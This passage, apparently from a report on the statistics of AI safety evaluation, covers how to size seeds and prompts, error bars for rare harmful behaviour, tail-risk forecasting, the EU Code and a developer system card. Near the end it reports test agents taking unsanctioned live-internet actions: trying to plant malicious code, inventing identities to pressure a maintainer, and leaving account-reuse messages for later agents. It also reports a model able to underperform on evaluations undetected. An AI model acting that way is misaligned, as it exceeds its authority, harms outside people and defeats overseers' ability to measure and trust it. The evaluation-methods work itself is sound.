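Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points between variants, 4 between prompts and 10 between runs, with no interaction. With 4 variants, 3 prompts and 50 seeds per combination, the variance of the mean score is 9/4 + 16/3 + 100/600 = 7.75, so the standard error is 2.78 points. The prompts contribute 5.33 of that variance because there are only three of them. Scores vary more between runs than between prompts, but averaging over 600 runs reduces that contribution to 0.17.

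| Variants | Prompts | Seeds | Total runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 600 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 | 600 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 150 | 1 | 600 | 1.59 |
| 12 | 50 | 1 | 600 | 1.11 |

Doubling the prompts and halving the seeds lowers the standard error from 2.78 to 2.25 without adding runs. Increasing the runs from 60 to 600 with the same three prompts lowers it by less.

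If runs were the only expense, one seed per prompt would always give the smallest standard error. But someone has to write each prompt and check that it keeps the meaning, and with a single seed the evaluator can't tell the effect of a wording from chance. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per prompt, counted over all variants, is:

runs per prompt = (σ_S / σ_P) × √(cost of a prompt / cost of a run)

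If a new prompt uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, this gives 2.5 × 10 = 25 runs per prompt, or about six seeds for each of the four variants, so fifty seeds would be far too many.

Which terms count toward the standard error depends on the claim. If an evaluator wants to know only about these four variants, and not about a wider population of models, the variants aren't a sample and the first term drops out. The standard error is then 2.35 points with three prompts and 1.68 with six.

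### Crossed and nested designs

The formula assumes a crossed design, in which every variant gets the same prompts. In a nested design, each variant gets its own prompts. With four variants and three prompts per variant, a nested test uses twelve different prompts instead of three. This reduces the prompt term from 16/3 to 16/12 and the standard error of the overall average from 2.78 to 1.94.

Nested designs are a poor choice for comparing variants. In a crossed design, two variants answer the same three prompts, so an unusually provocative wording raises both rates and its effect cancels out of the difference. With 50 seeds per prompt, the standard error of that difference is 1.15 points in the crossed design and 3.46 in the nested one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces *evalstats*, a software package that favours paired comparisons for this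 reason.

Prompt effects cancel completely only if they are the same for both models, but in Zhou and colleagues' test, switching to Chinese shifted two models' results in opposite directions. If an interaction between model and prompt had a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error in the crossed design would rise from 1.15 to 3.46. Adding prompts would reduce that error much more than adding seeds.

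Requests can also be nested. A benchmark may contain ten versions of one template, or many questions about one document, and these resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different details. Qiu had a small model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew 100 of them and recorded how much the score varied:

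| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | How often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 2 from each of 50 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 5 from each of 20 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 from each of 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals in the last column treat the problems as independent. Their average width stayed between 13 and 14 points while the real variation more than tripled.

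This is the same calculation as for the effective number of models, applied to problems. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template, so 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from twelve software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, and taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Both are capability tests, and a list of harmful requests could be closer to either, depending on how it was written.

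An evaluator can estimate these quantities from a pilot, a small trial before the main test. Using 15 of the original questions, Qiu predicted that drawing from ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and on the remaining questions the factor was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 splits of the questions, and individual pilots were off by up to 16%. The prediction had to account for the limited number of templates, since the textbook formula, which assumes an unlimited number, gave 2.77.

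A pilot with very few prompts is nearly useless for planning. If prompt effects are normally distributed and the evaluator estimates their standard deviation from three prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten prompts, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

### Error bars for small tests

Most published scores used to have no error bars at all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to adopt standard statistical practice, including wider error bars for groups of related questions and a calculation, before the test, of how many questions it needs. The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n answers is:

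p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem assume that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the theorem for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In the paper's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and they did worse with fewer.

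The formula fails most badly where safety evaluators need it. If no answer is harmful, p is 0 and so is the width of the interval, which would mean that 20 clean answers prove a rate of exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 20 answers, the two formulas give:

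| Harmful answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 8 of 20 | 18.5% to 61.5% | 21.9% to 61.3% |

The two nearly agree when the rate is moderate. Near zero, the usual formula gives a negative rate or false certainty.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after k harmful answers in n the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which most statistical software includes. For 0 of 20, the central 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 16.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

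None of these intervals can make up for having too few prompts. Qiu tested a common method for handling related items, which resamples whole groups from the collected data to see how much the score changes. With 40 programming tasks from two software projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because data from one project can't show how projects differ. Similarly, an evaluator who uses only one wording can't tell how scores vary across wordings, however many seeds they run. *evalstats* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

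### Hierarchical models

An evaluator with several small groups of results can analyse each group alone, which gives noisy estimates, or merge them, which hides their differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise that treats the groups as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with each group's own rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The method can represent repeated runs within items, items within topics and topics within broader domains, and is designed particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Small samples are hard to avoid when AI agents do the tasks, since one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars.

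The model pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group has little data (partial pooling). In the simplest version, where the spread between prompts and between runs is known, the estimate for one prompt with n runs is:

estimate = w × (the prompt's own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average)

w = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_S² / n)

With the earlier standard deviations of 4 points between prompts and 10 between runs, w is 0.44 after five runs. If the overall harmful-response rate is 8% and one prompt averages 17% over those five runs, its pooled estimate is 12%. If the prompt's average is still 17% after 50 runs, w is 0.89 and the estimate is 16%.

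This usually improves accuracy, because the highest of several noisy averages is probably too high. But it is risky for a safety claim about the worst wording. If one wording really does produce harmful answers and has had only five runs, the model's estimate for it will be too close to normal. When a prompt has a high raw average, the evaluator should run it more often.

Luettgau and colleagues' first worked example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers is close to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two. The midpoint is the right overall score only if coding and reasoning matter equally, so using it is a choice of weights. They also find that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their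 own 95% intervals, but a bar of one standard error is always about half as wide as a 95% interval. Their interval for reasoning is 83% to 85%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives the same range. When a group has thousands of answers, the hierarchical model adds little to the estimate for that group.

Their argument about thresholds applies to any claim about how high a rate is. A developer's policy may require action when a score passes 25%, but the difference between 24.9% and 25.1% doesn't separate harmless models from dangerous ones. They suggest basing the decision on the probability that the true rate has passed the limit. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the harmful-response rate exceeds 2% is still 65% after 20 clean answers, and 5% after 150. The 65% figure depends heavily on the prior, which gave a 50% chance to a rate above 50%. An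 evaluator with few runs should therefore state the prior and show the result under another one.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one, but this rule is unsafe for small tests. A model with no harmful answers in 20 has an interval of 0% to 16%, and a thoroughly tested model might have one of 4% to 6%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the first model's rate could be nearly zero or three times as high as the second's. To establish that two models are about equally safe, an evaluator needs the interval for the difference between their rates to fall within a margin fixed beforehand.

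### What ten attempts can settle

If two AI agents each try ten times to break into a simulated company network, and one succeeds three times and the other six, the second looks twice as capable.

Under Fisher's exact test, if the agents were equally good and the nine completions had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would occur 37% of the time. The 95% Wilson intervals for the completion rates are 11% to 60% for the first agent and 31% to 83% for the second. With the first agent at three completions, the second would have needed nine for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, each agent needs about 50 attempts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

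The same ten attempts do prove that the first agent can carry out the attack, since three of them succeeded, and one success would have been enough. Whether ten runs are too few therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare rates or find out if a behaviour is possible.

Three runs per item, a common number, give a rough picture of how consistent a model is. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) counts a factual question as hallucinated if none of the sampled answers contains the correct one, then labels it by whether more than half of those answers agree with each other or they scatter. Its main experiments use three seeds, but for 150 questions and one model, LLaDA 8B, it used eighteen. The labels from three seeds matched those from eighteen for about 79% of the hallucinated questions.

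The 79% concerns whether errors repeat, not whether the model makes an error. It is based on the share of answers that fall in the largest matching group. With three answers, that share can only be a third, two thirds or one, so it is unsurprising that a single draw of three seeds missed the eighteen-seed value by 0.14 on average. Larsen's three-answer majorities were right more often, mainly because most of those requests received nearly the same label every time. Darshan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish that three seeds are enough in general.

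The study also shows that a model's answers can agree across any number of seeds and still be wrong. In three of the four models, more than half of the questions that led to hallucinations produced the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Instead of fixing the number of runs, an evaluator can continue until the result is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the intervals reach a width chosen in advance. An evaluator who instead checks for a significant difference at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first one, will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists, rather than the intended 5%. A precision rule also needs a suitable interval, because the usual formula gives a width of zero when the first few answers are all clean, which would end the test at once. Any such rule can be checked as in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which compares the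 conclusions from a full evaluation of 2,000 trials with those from only the trials before the rule would have stopped it.

### No failures in n runs

The clean test is the hardest result to interpret. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rules out any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate left satisfies:

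(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in 300 runs could still have a rate of about 1%. The table compares this limit with the chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
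|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If a developer ran the 300-run test on 30 models that each show the behaviour once in 10,000 runs on average, they would expect to see it in about one of the models. To support a claim of "less than once in a million", the evaluator needs about three million runs without seeing the behaviour.

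For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the limit is 4.6/n. One failure among the n runs raises the 95% limit from 3/n to 4.7/n.

The bound also applies only to harmful answers that the judge detects. If the judge detects 60% of them, n verdicts with no answer flagged as harmful rule out only rates above 5/n.

Independence matters even more here than for averages. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of three wordings with 100 seeds each. The 1% limit holds for a user who picks one of those three wordings at random. But for the whole population of wordings, the evaluator has a sample of only three, and the exact formula with n = 3 gives a limit of 63%. If 63% of all wordings regularly triggered the behaviour, a random sample of three would still include none of them 5% of the time. If the evaluator had instead run 300 randomly drawn wordings once each, the 1% limit would apply to the whole population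 of wordings.

### Forecasting a behaviour nobody has seen

Three million runs are too many for most tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare behaviours from fewer runs. They use each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fresh answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would probably both look safe after one answer, though the second is 100 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

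The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. The evaluator can sample many answers, or calculate the model's probability of writing one specific harmful text.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
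4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as the top one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, which engineers also use for floods. Its effect is easiest to see in invented numbers. Suppose that the top query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the top one in a thousand has 1 in 1,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −4 to −3, or three quarters of its size. The line implies that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters again:

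| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

The last two rows are forecasts about queries that nobody has tried.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a few queries and check it against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When they forecast the risk from the worst single query, 72% were that close across all the test sizes and models they tried. The average error for these worst-query forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been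 off by much more.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure people. The method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits one bell-shaped curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases there, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

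Developers can use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten to judge whether a behaviour will probably appear in the first week of deployment or probably won't for years. But with that much error, an estimate of one in two million isn't enough to claim that the rate is below one in a million. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happened to score highest. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

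*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the probability that at least one of n new queries has a risk above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, this probability is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, when one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 10,000 new queries include at least one that does. The paper tests its forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, treating 30% of the total as the test and 70% as the deployment. Qiu's results suggest caution with this kind of split, because if paraphrases of one query fall on both sides, the supposedly new queries closely resemble the old ones and the forecast looks better than it would on new topics.

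### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a rare behaviour that appeared in July 2026 in a test that wasn't designed to find it. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

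Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The last column gives Wilson intervals on the assumption that the runs were independent:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
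| All seven | 122 | 10 | 5% to 14% |

The pooled rate of 8% doesn't match the rate for any single model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less. The other five models didn't show the behaviour in any run, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent in any one of them.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained line of activity by one agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore provide only a few independent pieces of evidence about how often the model starts to behave like this, and the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

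None of this affects the conclusion that such behaviour is possible. AISI discovered it when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, not by scoring the runs. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and those runs can't be counted as free of it until someone has checked them.

AISI can't say how likely the behaviour is outside its test. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and neither condition matches how the public uses these models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. The rate in public use could be far lower. Conditions may be closer to those in the test inside a company that gives its own agents wide access.

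The rule of three has the same weakness. It limits the rate under the test's conditions, and it limits the rate in deployment only if deployment draws its requests, settings and tools from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption and didn't study what happens when it fails. If a share q of real use is of a kind that the test left out, the clean runs put no limit on the rate there, so the most that the evaluator can conclude is:

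highest overall rate ≈ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 30,000 clean runs and a q of 1%, the overall limit is 1.01%, although the test alone suggests a limit of 0.01%. Another 30,000 clean runs of the same test would lower the overall limit only to about 1.005%, but 300 clean runs on the 1% of use that the test misses would lower it to roughly 0.02%.

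## What do current standards and developers' reports require?

Official documents leave most of these choices to the evaluator. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) and the guidance that NAAIMES published in July 2026 both call for repeated testing. But neither sets a minimum number of runs, or a share of seeds, wordings or model versions that must agree before a result counts as robust.

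### Law, promises and advice

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission, only a small number of developers have such models.

The voluntary Code explains in detail how to evaluate them. Developers that sign it promise to follow it, and can use it to show the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, that they comply with the Act. They accept that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models, and thinks it may shape practice elsewhere.

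In the United States, the comparable documents come from NIST. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, an initial public draft of preliminary, voluntary practices. The draft was open for comment until the end of March, and NAAIMES's July guidance still links to it. NIST's AI 800-3, which separates performance on a benchmark from performance across similar questions, has no draft label. It demonstrates a statistical method on 22 models and three capability benchmarks. The method can divide the variation in scores into its sources and estimate how hard each item is, but the report offers it as an additional tool for evaluators and does not require it.

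The Code and NAAIMES's guidance compare as follows:

| Subject | EU Code | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but a promise once signed | Advice to independent evaluators |
| Repeated runs | "re-running model evaluations multiple times", as one example of good method | "run multiple trials per item" |
| Prompts | Varying "the strength of prompts", as an example | Improve prompts on items kept apart from the final test |
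| Model versions | Report how scores compare "across the model versions" | Record the version and provider |
| Uncertainty | "statistical significance and statistical power", as examples | "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" |
| Required share of agreement | None | None |

### What a signatory of the Code promises

Signatories promise to evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour". The Code divides this into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

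Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A developer can demonstrate it by using large enough samples or by repeating the evaluation "under different conditions and in different environments". The Code introduces these methods with "e.g.", rather than with "including", which its glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A signatory that ran a test once and showed in another way that the result was accurate could therefore argue that it had kept its promise.

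The AI Office could reply to this argument that a single run of a noisy test doesn't meet the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, since the Code also says it should be interpreted in light of that purpose. A signatory that relies on repeated runs probably can't just change the seed, because the Code's example about re-running includes "varying individual parts of model evaluations", such as the strength of the prompts or the safety measures. "Strength" seems to mean how hard a prompt pushes the model, so it is unclear whether ten mild paraphrases would count.

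Reproducibility is narrower than robustness. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A test can be reproducible in this sense even if its result depends on how the prompt is worded, as Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini did.

External validity means that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory can support this by documenting how diverse the test environment is and how it differs from real use. The Code addresses uses that the test leaves out only through this disclosure, since it sets no limit on how much the test environment may differ from real use.

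The rules on model versions are more demanding. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safety measures, and widely used versions, so testing only the best-protected version would leave a gap. However, the standard of rigour applies in full only to the complete risk assessment, which signatories must carry out at least before putting a model on the market. During development, they can use "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet the standard, so a result from an intermediate checkpoint may have much weaker support than one from the released model.

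When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, for instance because evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities or similar assessments have been wrong before. A margin suits level claims, where distance from the limit matters, but the Code doesn't specify how wide it should be.

Samwald and colleagues did set other numbers, including 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The report to the AI Office must contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five examples help a reader understand what a test involved, but they are almost no evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. If 1% of answers were harmful, five random ones would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

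### A unanimity rule for exemptions

The closest thing to an agreement rule in the Code concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks were acceptable. Developers don't need to arrange independent external evaluations for such a model. One condition is that its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores are safer because these benchmarks measure capabilities that could cause harm. The developer must also have no reason to expect a new kind of risk, or a material increase in risk from any known difference between the models.

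This is a comparison claim with a threshold of 100%, applied across benchmarks instead of runs. Its strictness depends on the size of the "negligible" margin. Suppose that two models are equally capable and take ten independent benchmarks, with ties too rare to matter. The new model is as likely to score higher as lower on each, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher on all ten. The result changes a great deal if the developer tolerates small increases:

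| Increase allowed on each benchmark | Chance that an equally capable model passes all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One standard error of the difference | 18% |
| Two standard errors | 79% |

A developer could also pass more easily by using fewer benchmarks, or small ones, whose standard errors are larger. The Code's provision for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors partly guards against this, because a developer with noisy scores would need the new model to score clearly lower. The Code gives no figure for either margin, so two developers with identical scores could reach different conclusions.

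### Guidance for evaluators

NAAIMES is more direct about repetition. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, starting with a small trial to limit costs, and to balance the number against their budget. It doesn't specify a number but asks them to record the one they chose. It also recommends a power analysis to calculate how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

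NAAIMES's guidance on prompts is mainly about finding wording that brings out what the model can do. Evaluators should try different prompts on one set of items and report the final result on another, so that they don't choose a prompt that happens to suit the test items. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items matters more. Running the final test on only a quarter of the items makes its error bar about twice as wide as running it on all of them.

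Testing a model with an optimised prompt gives its score under favourable wording but doesn't measure how much the score depends on wording. Evaluators are supposed to document how each change of prompt affected the results, so their records could contain some of that information. But NAAIMES also accepts that different models may need different prompts. If the prompts differ, a comparison between models compares each one at its best, and the effects of wording no longer cancel out.

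NAAIMES is stricter about judges. When evaluators compare models, they should always use the same graders and scoring criteria, and they should check a judge model against human labels on a representative sample. Using several judges or several sets of instructions is optional. Zhang's results suggest this is worth making standard for safety tests, because a fixed set of instructions hides how much the rate depends on them.

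NAAIMES also recommends preregistration as best practice. Evaluators settle the experiments and draft the report before they start testing. An evaluator who preregistered a limit for judging agreement couldn't pick a more convenient one after seeing the rates.

NAAIMES leaves out refusal tests and other tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests of AI agents that use tools, and the interpretation of results. Its advice therefore doesn't cover a claim that a model robustly refuses harmful requests.

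For agent tests, NAAIMES refers evaluators to other sources, including an example protocol from METR. METR (2025) also publishes a template, last updated in August 2025, that developers can adapt when they write a safety framework under the EU Code. The template has a section on conducting rigorous evaluations, but METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent what it considers a good framework.

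METR and AISI have sometimes done more than these documents require. For example, METR produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and AISI developed software for hierarchical models. Both organisations are well equipped and chose to do this extra work, and other evaluators are not required to do the same.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what safeguards they added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the release of the company's most capable widely available model on September 3. It uses several different standards of success:

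| Evaluation | Prompts | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks | A fixed set of attacks concerning biology, violence and cybersecurity | Share of attacks refused, with 95% intervals |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adapt to the model's answers | Share of cases in which all of n attacks fail |
| Indirect prompt injection | Automated attacks hidden in content that an AI agent reads | Average success in resisting attacks, 99.79% |
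| Production Benchmarks | Difficult cases based on real conversations | Share of safe responses |

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests and the Production Benchmarks without the extra safeguards, such as classifiers, that protect the deployed model. In its descriptions of these tests, OpenAI doesn't state how many times it ran Astra on each prompt with a different seed.

For the static test, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra couldn't do well on those just by having trained against the same attacker. But the comparison with older models favors Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attackers were trying to beat earlier models. A 95% interval doesn't correct for this bias. The test can show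 that Astra resists a set of known attacks, but not how much of its lead would remain if the attackers targeted Astra.

The multi-turn test comes closer to answering that, since its attackers can respond to the model they face. It also has the strictest rule for repetition. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass about 90% of the time with ten attempts, but only about 37% of the time with a hundred. This rule is sensible when one success is enough for the attacker, but it means a pass rate can't be interpreted unless the report gives n.

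The prompt injection results are averages over queries, so they look much better than a worst-case figure would. Astra scored 99.79% and its predecessor 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 at that rate would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also reports 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. If that figure came from one failure in 10,000 queries, the true failure rate could be almost five times as high.

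Some of the card's claims depend on how OpenAI treats small differences. In tests that combine text and images, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, but OpenAI notes that the decline was not statistically significant. The models may be equally safe, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. In the accompanying text, OpenAI mentions significance for this decline but not for the improvements in the other categories. Readers would need the same significance test for both to count how many categories improved.

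OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags matters more than the number of tasks for judging whether this difference could be due to chance. If flags were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 against 10 about 30% of the time, but would almost never produce one as large as 500 against 1,000.

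### Moving versions and limited budgets

Comparing scores over time is even harder. OpenAI warns that its evaluations are "subject to some variation" and that policies, graders and data sets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare new scores with those in older system cards. Its results for older models may also come from later versions than the ones first released. A higher score in a newer card could therefore reflect a change in the model, the grader or the test.

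The Astra card changed within weeks of its release. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark it had configured wrongly and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. On September 9, it had expanded the limitations of the alignment results and cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had specific grounds for caution, because Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when instructed to do so. The Code asks signatories to minimise the risk of such underperformance, which running the same test more often wouldn't reveal.

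Evaluators limit repetition mostly because of money and time. NAAIMES notes that evaluations use computing power and staff, and that independent evaluators often have few resources. It considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and what an evaluator with a small budget should do first. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends tiered evaluation, with the most rigorous and costly safety tests reserved for some models.

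Signatories of the Code can less easily cite cost as a reason not to repeat runs, because they promise to give their evaluation teams enough computing power for long runs and repeats. They can still decide that an earlier assessment remains appropriate and doesn't need repeating. The AI Office receives the detailed results and can ask for more samples, but the Code only requires developers to publish a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider who finds no repeated runs in a public summary therefore can't tell whether the developer didn't do any or didn't report them.

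## Which criterion suits which safety claim?

Neither the EU Code nor NAAIMES's guidance specifies what share of runs must agree, so evaluators have to choose their own rule. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI.

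No published AI safety standard seems to use a climate-style rule that tests for noise and then for agreement. Larsen comes closest by calling a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. But that rule measures consistency rather than safety, so a request that gets a fully harmful answer all 20 times has a perfect stability score.

Evaluators could adapt the IPCC's two-stage rule, though nobody has checked whether safety claims that pass it hold up better in deployment. It is one of six criteria worth comparing:

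1. Single run with an interval. Test one variant once and calculate a 95% confidence interval. The claim holds if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit, or of zero if the claim is about a change.
2. Mean and standard deviation over seeds. Repeat the test with several seeds and report both figures. The claim holds if the 95% interval for the mean is on the right side.
3. Sign vote. The claim holds if at least 80% of the variants changed in the claimed direction.
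4. Two-stage rule. At least 66% of the variants must show a change larger than γ = √2 × 1.645 × σ, where σ is now the standard error of one measured rate. At least 80% of all the variants must also have changed in the claimed direction.
5. Hierarchical estimate with a predictive interval. Estimate the average effect and the true spread between variants, then calculate a range that should contain the effect on a new variant 95% of the time. The claim holds if the whole range is on the right side.
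6. Worst-case limit. Set a limit that every variant must meet.

### The ten variants under each criterion

In the earlier example, ten variants received extra refusal training, and their harmful-response rates changed by −6, −5, −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −0.5 and +4 percentage points. The criteria give these verdicts on the claim that the training made the models safer:

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
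|---|---|---|
| Single run with an interval | −7.9 to −4.1 for variant 1, +2.1 to +5.9 for variant 10 | Depends on the variant tested |
| Mean and standard deviation | Mean −2.85, standard deviation 2.89, interval for the mean −4.9 to −0.8 | Safer on average |
| Sign vote | 9 of 10 improved | Passes |
| Two-stage rule | 9 of 10 exceed γ, 9 of 10 improved | Robust improvement |
| Predictive interval | −9.3 to +3.6 | A new variant could get worse |
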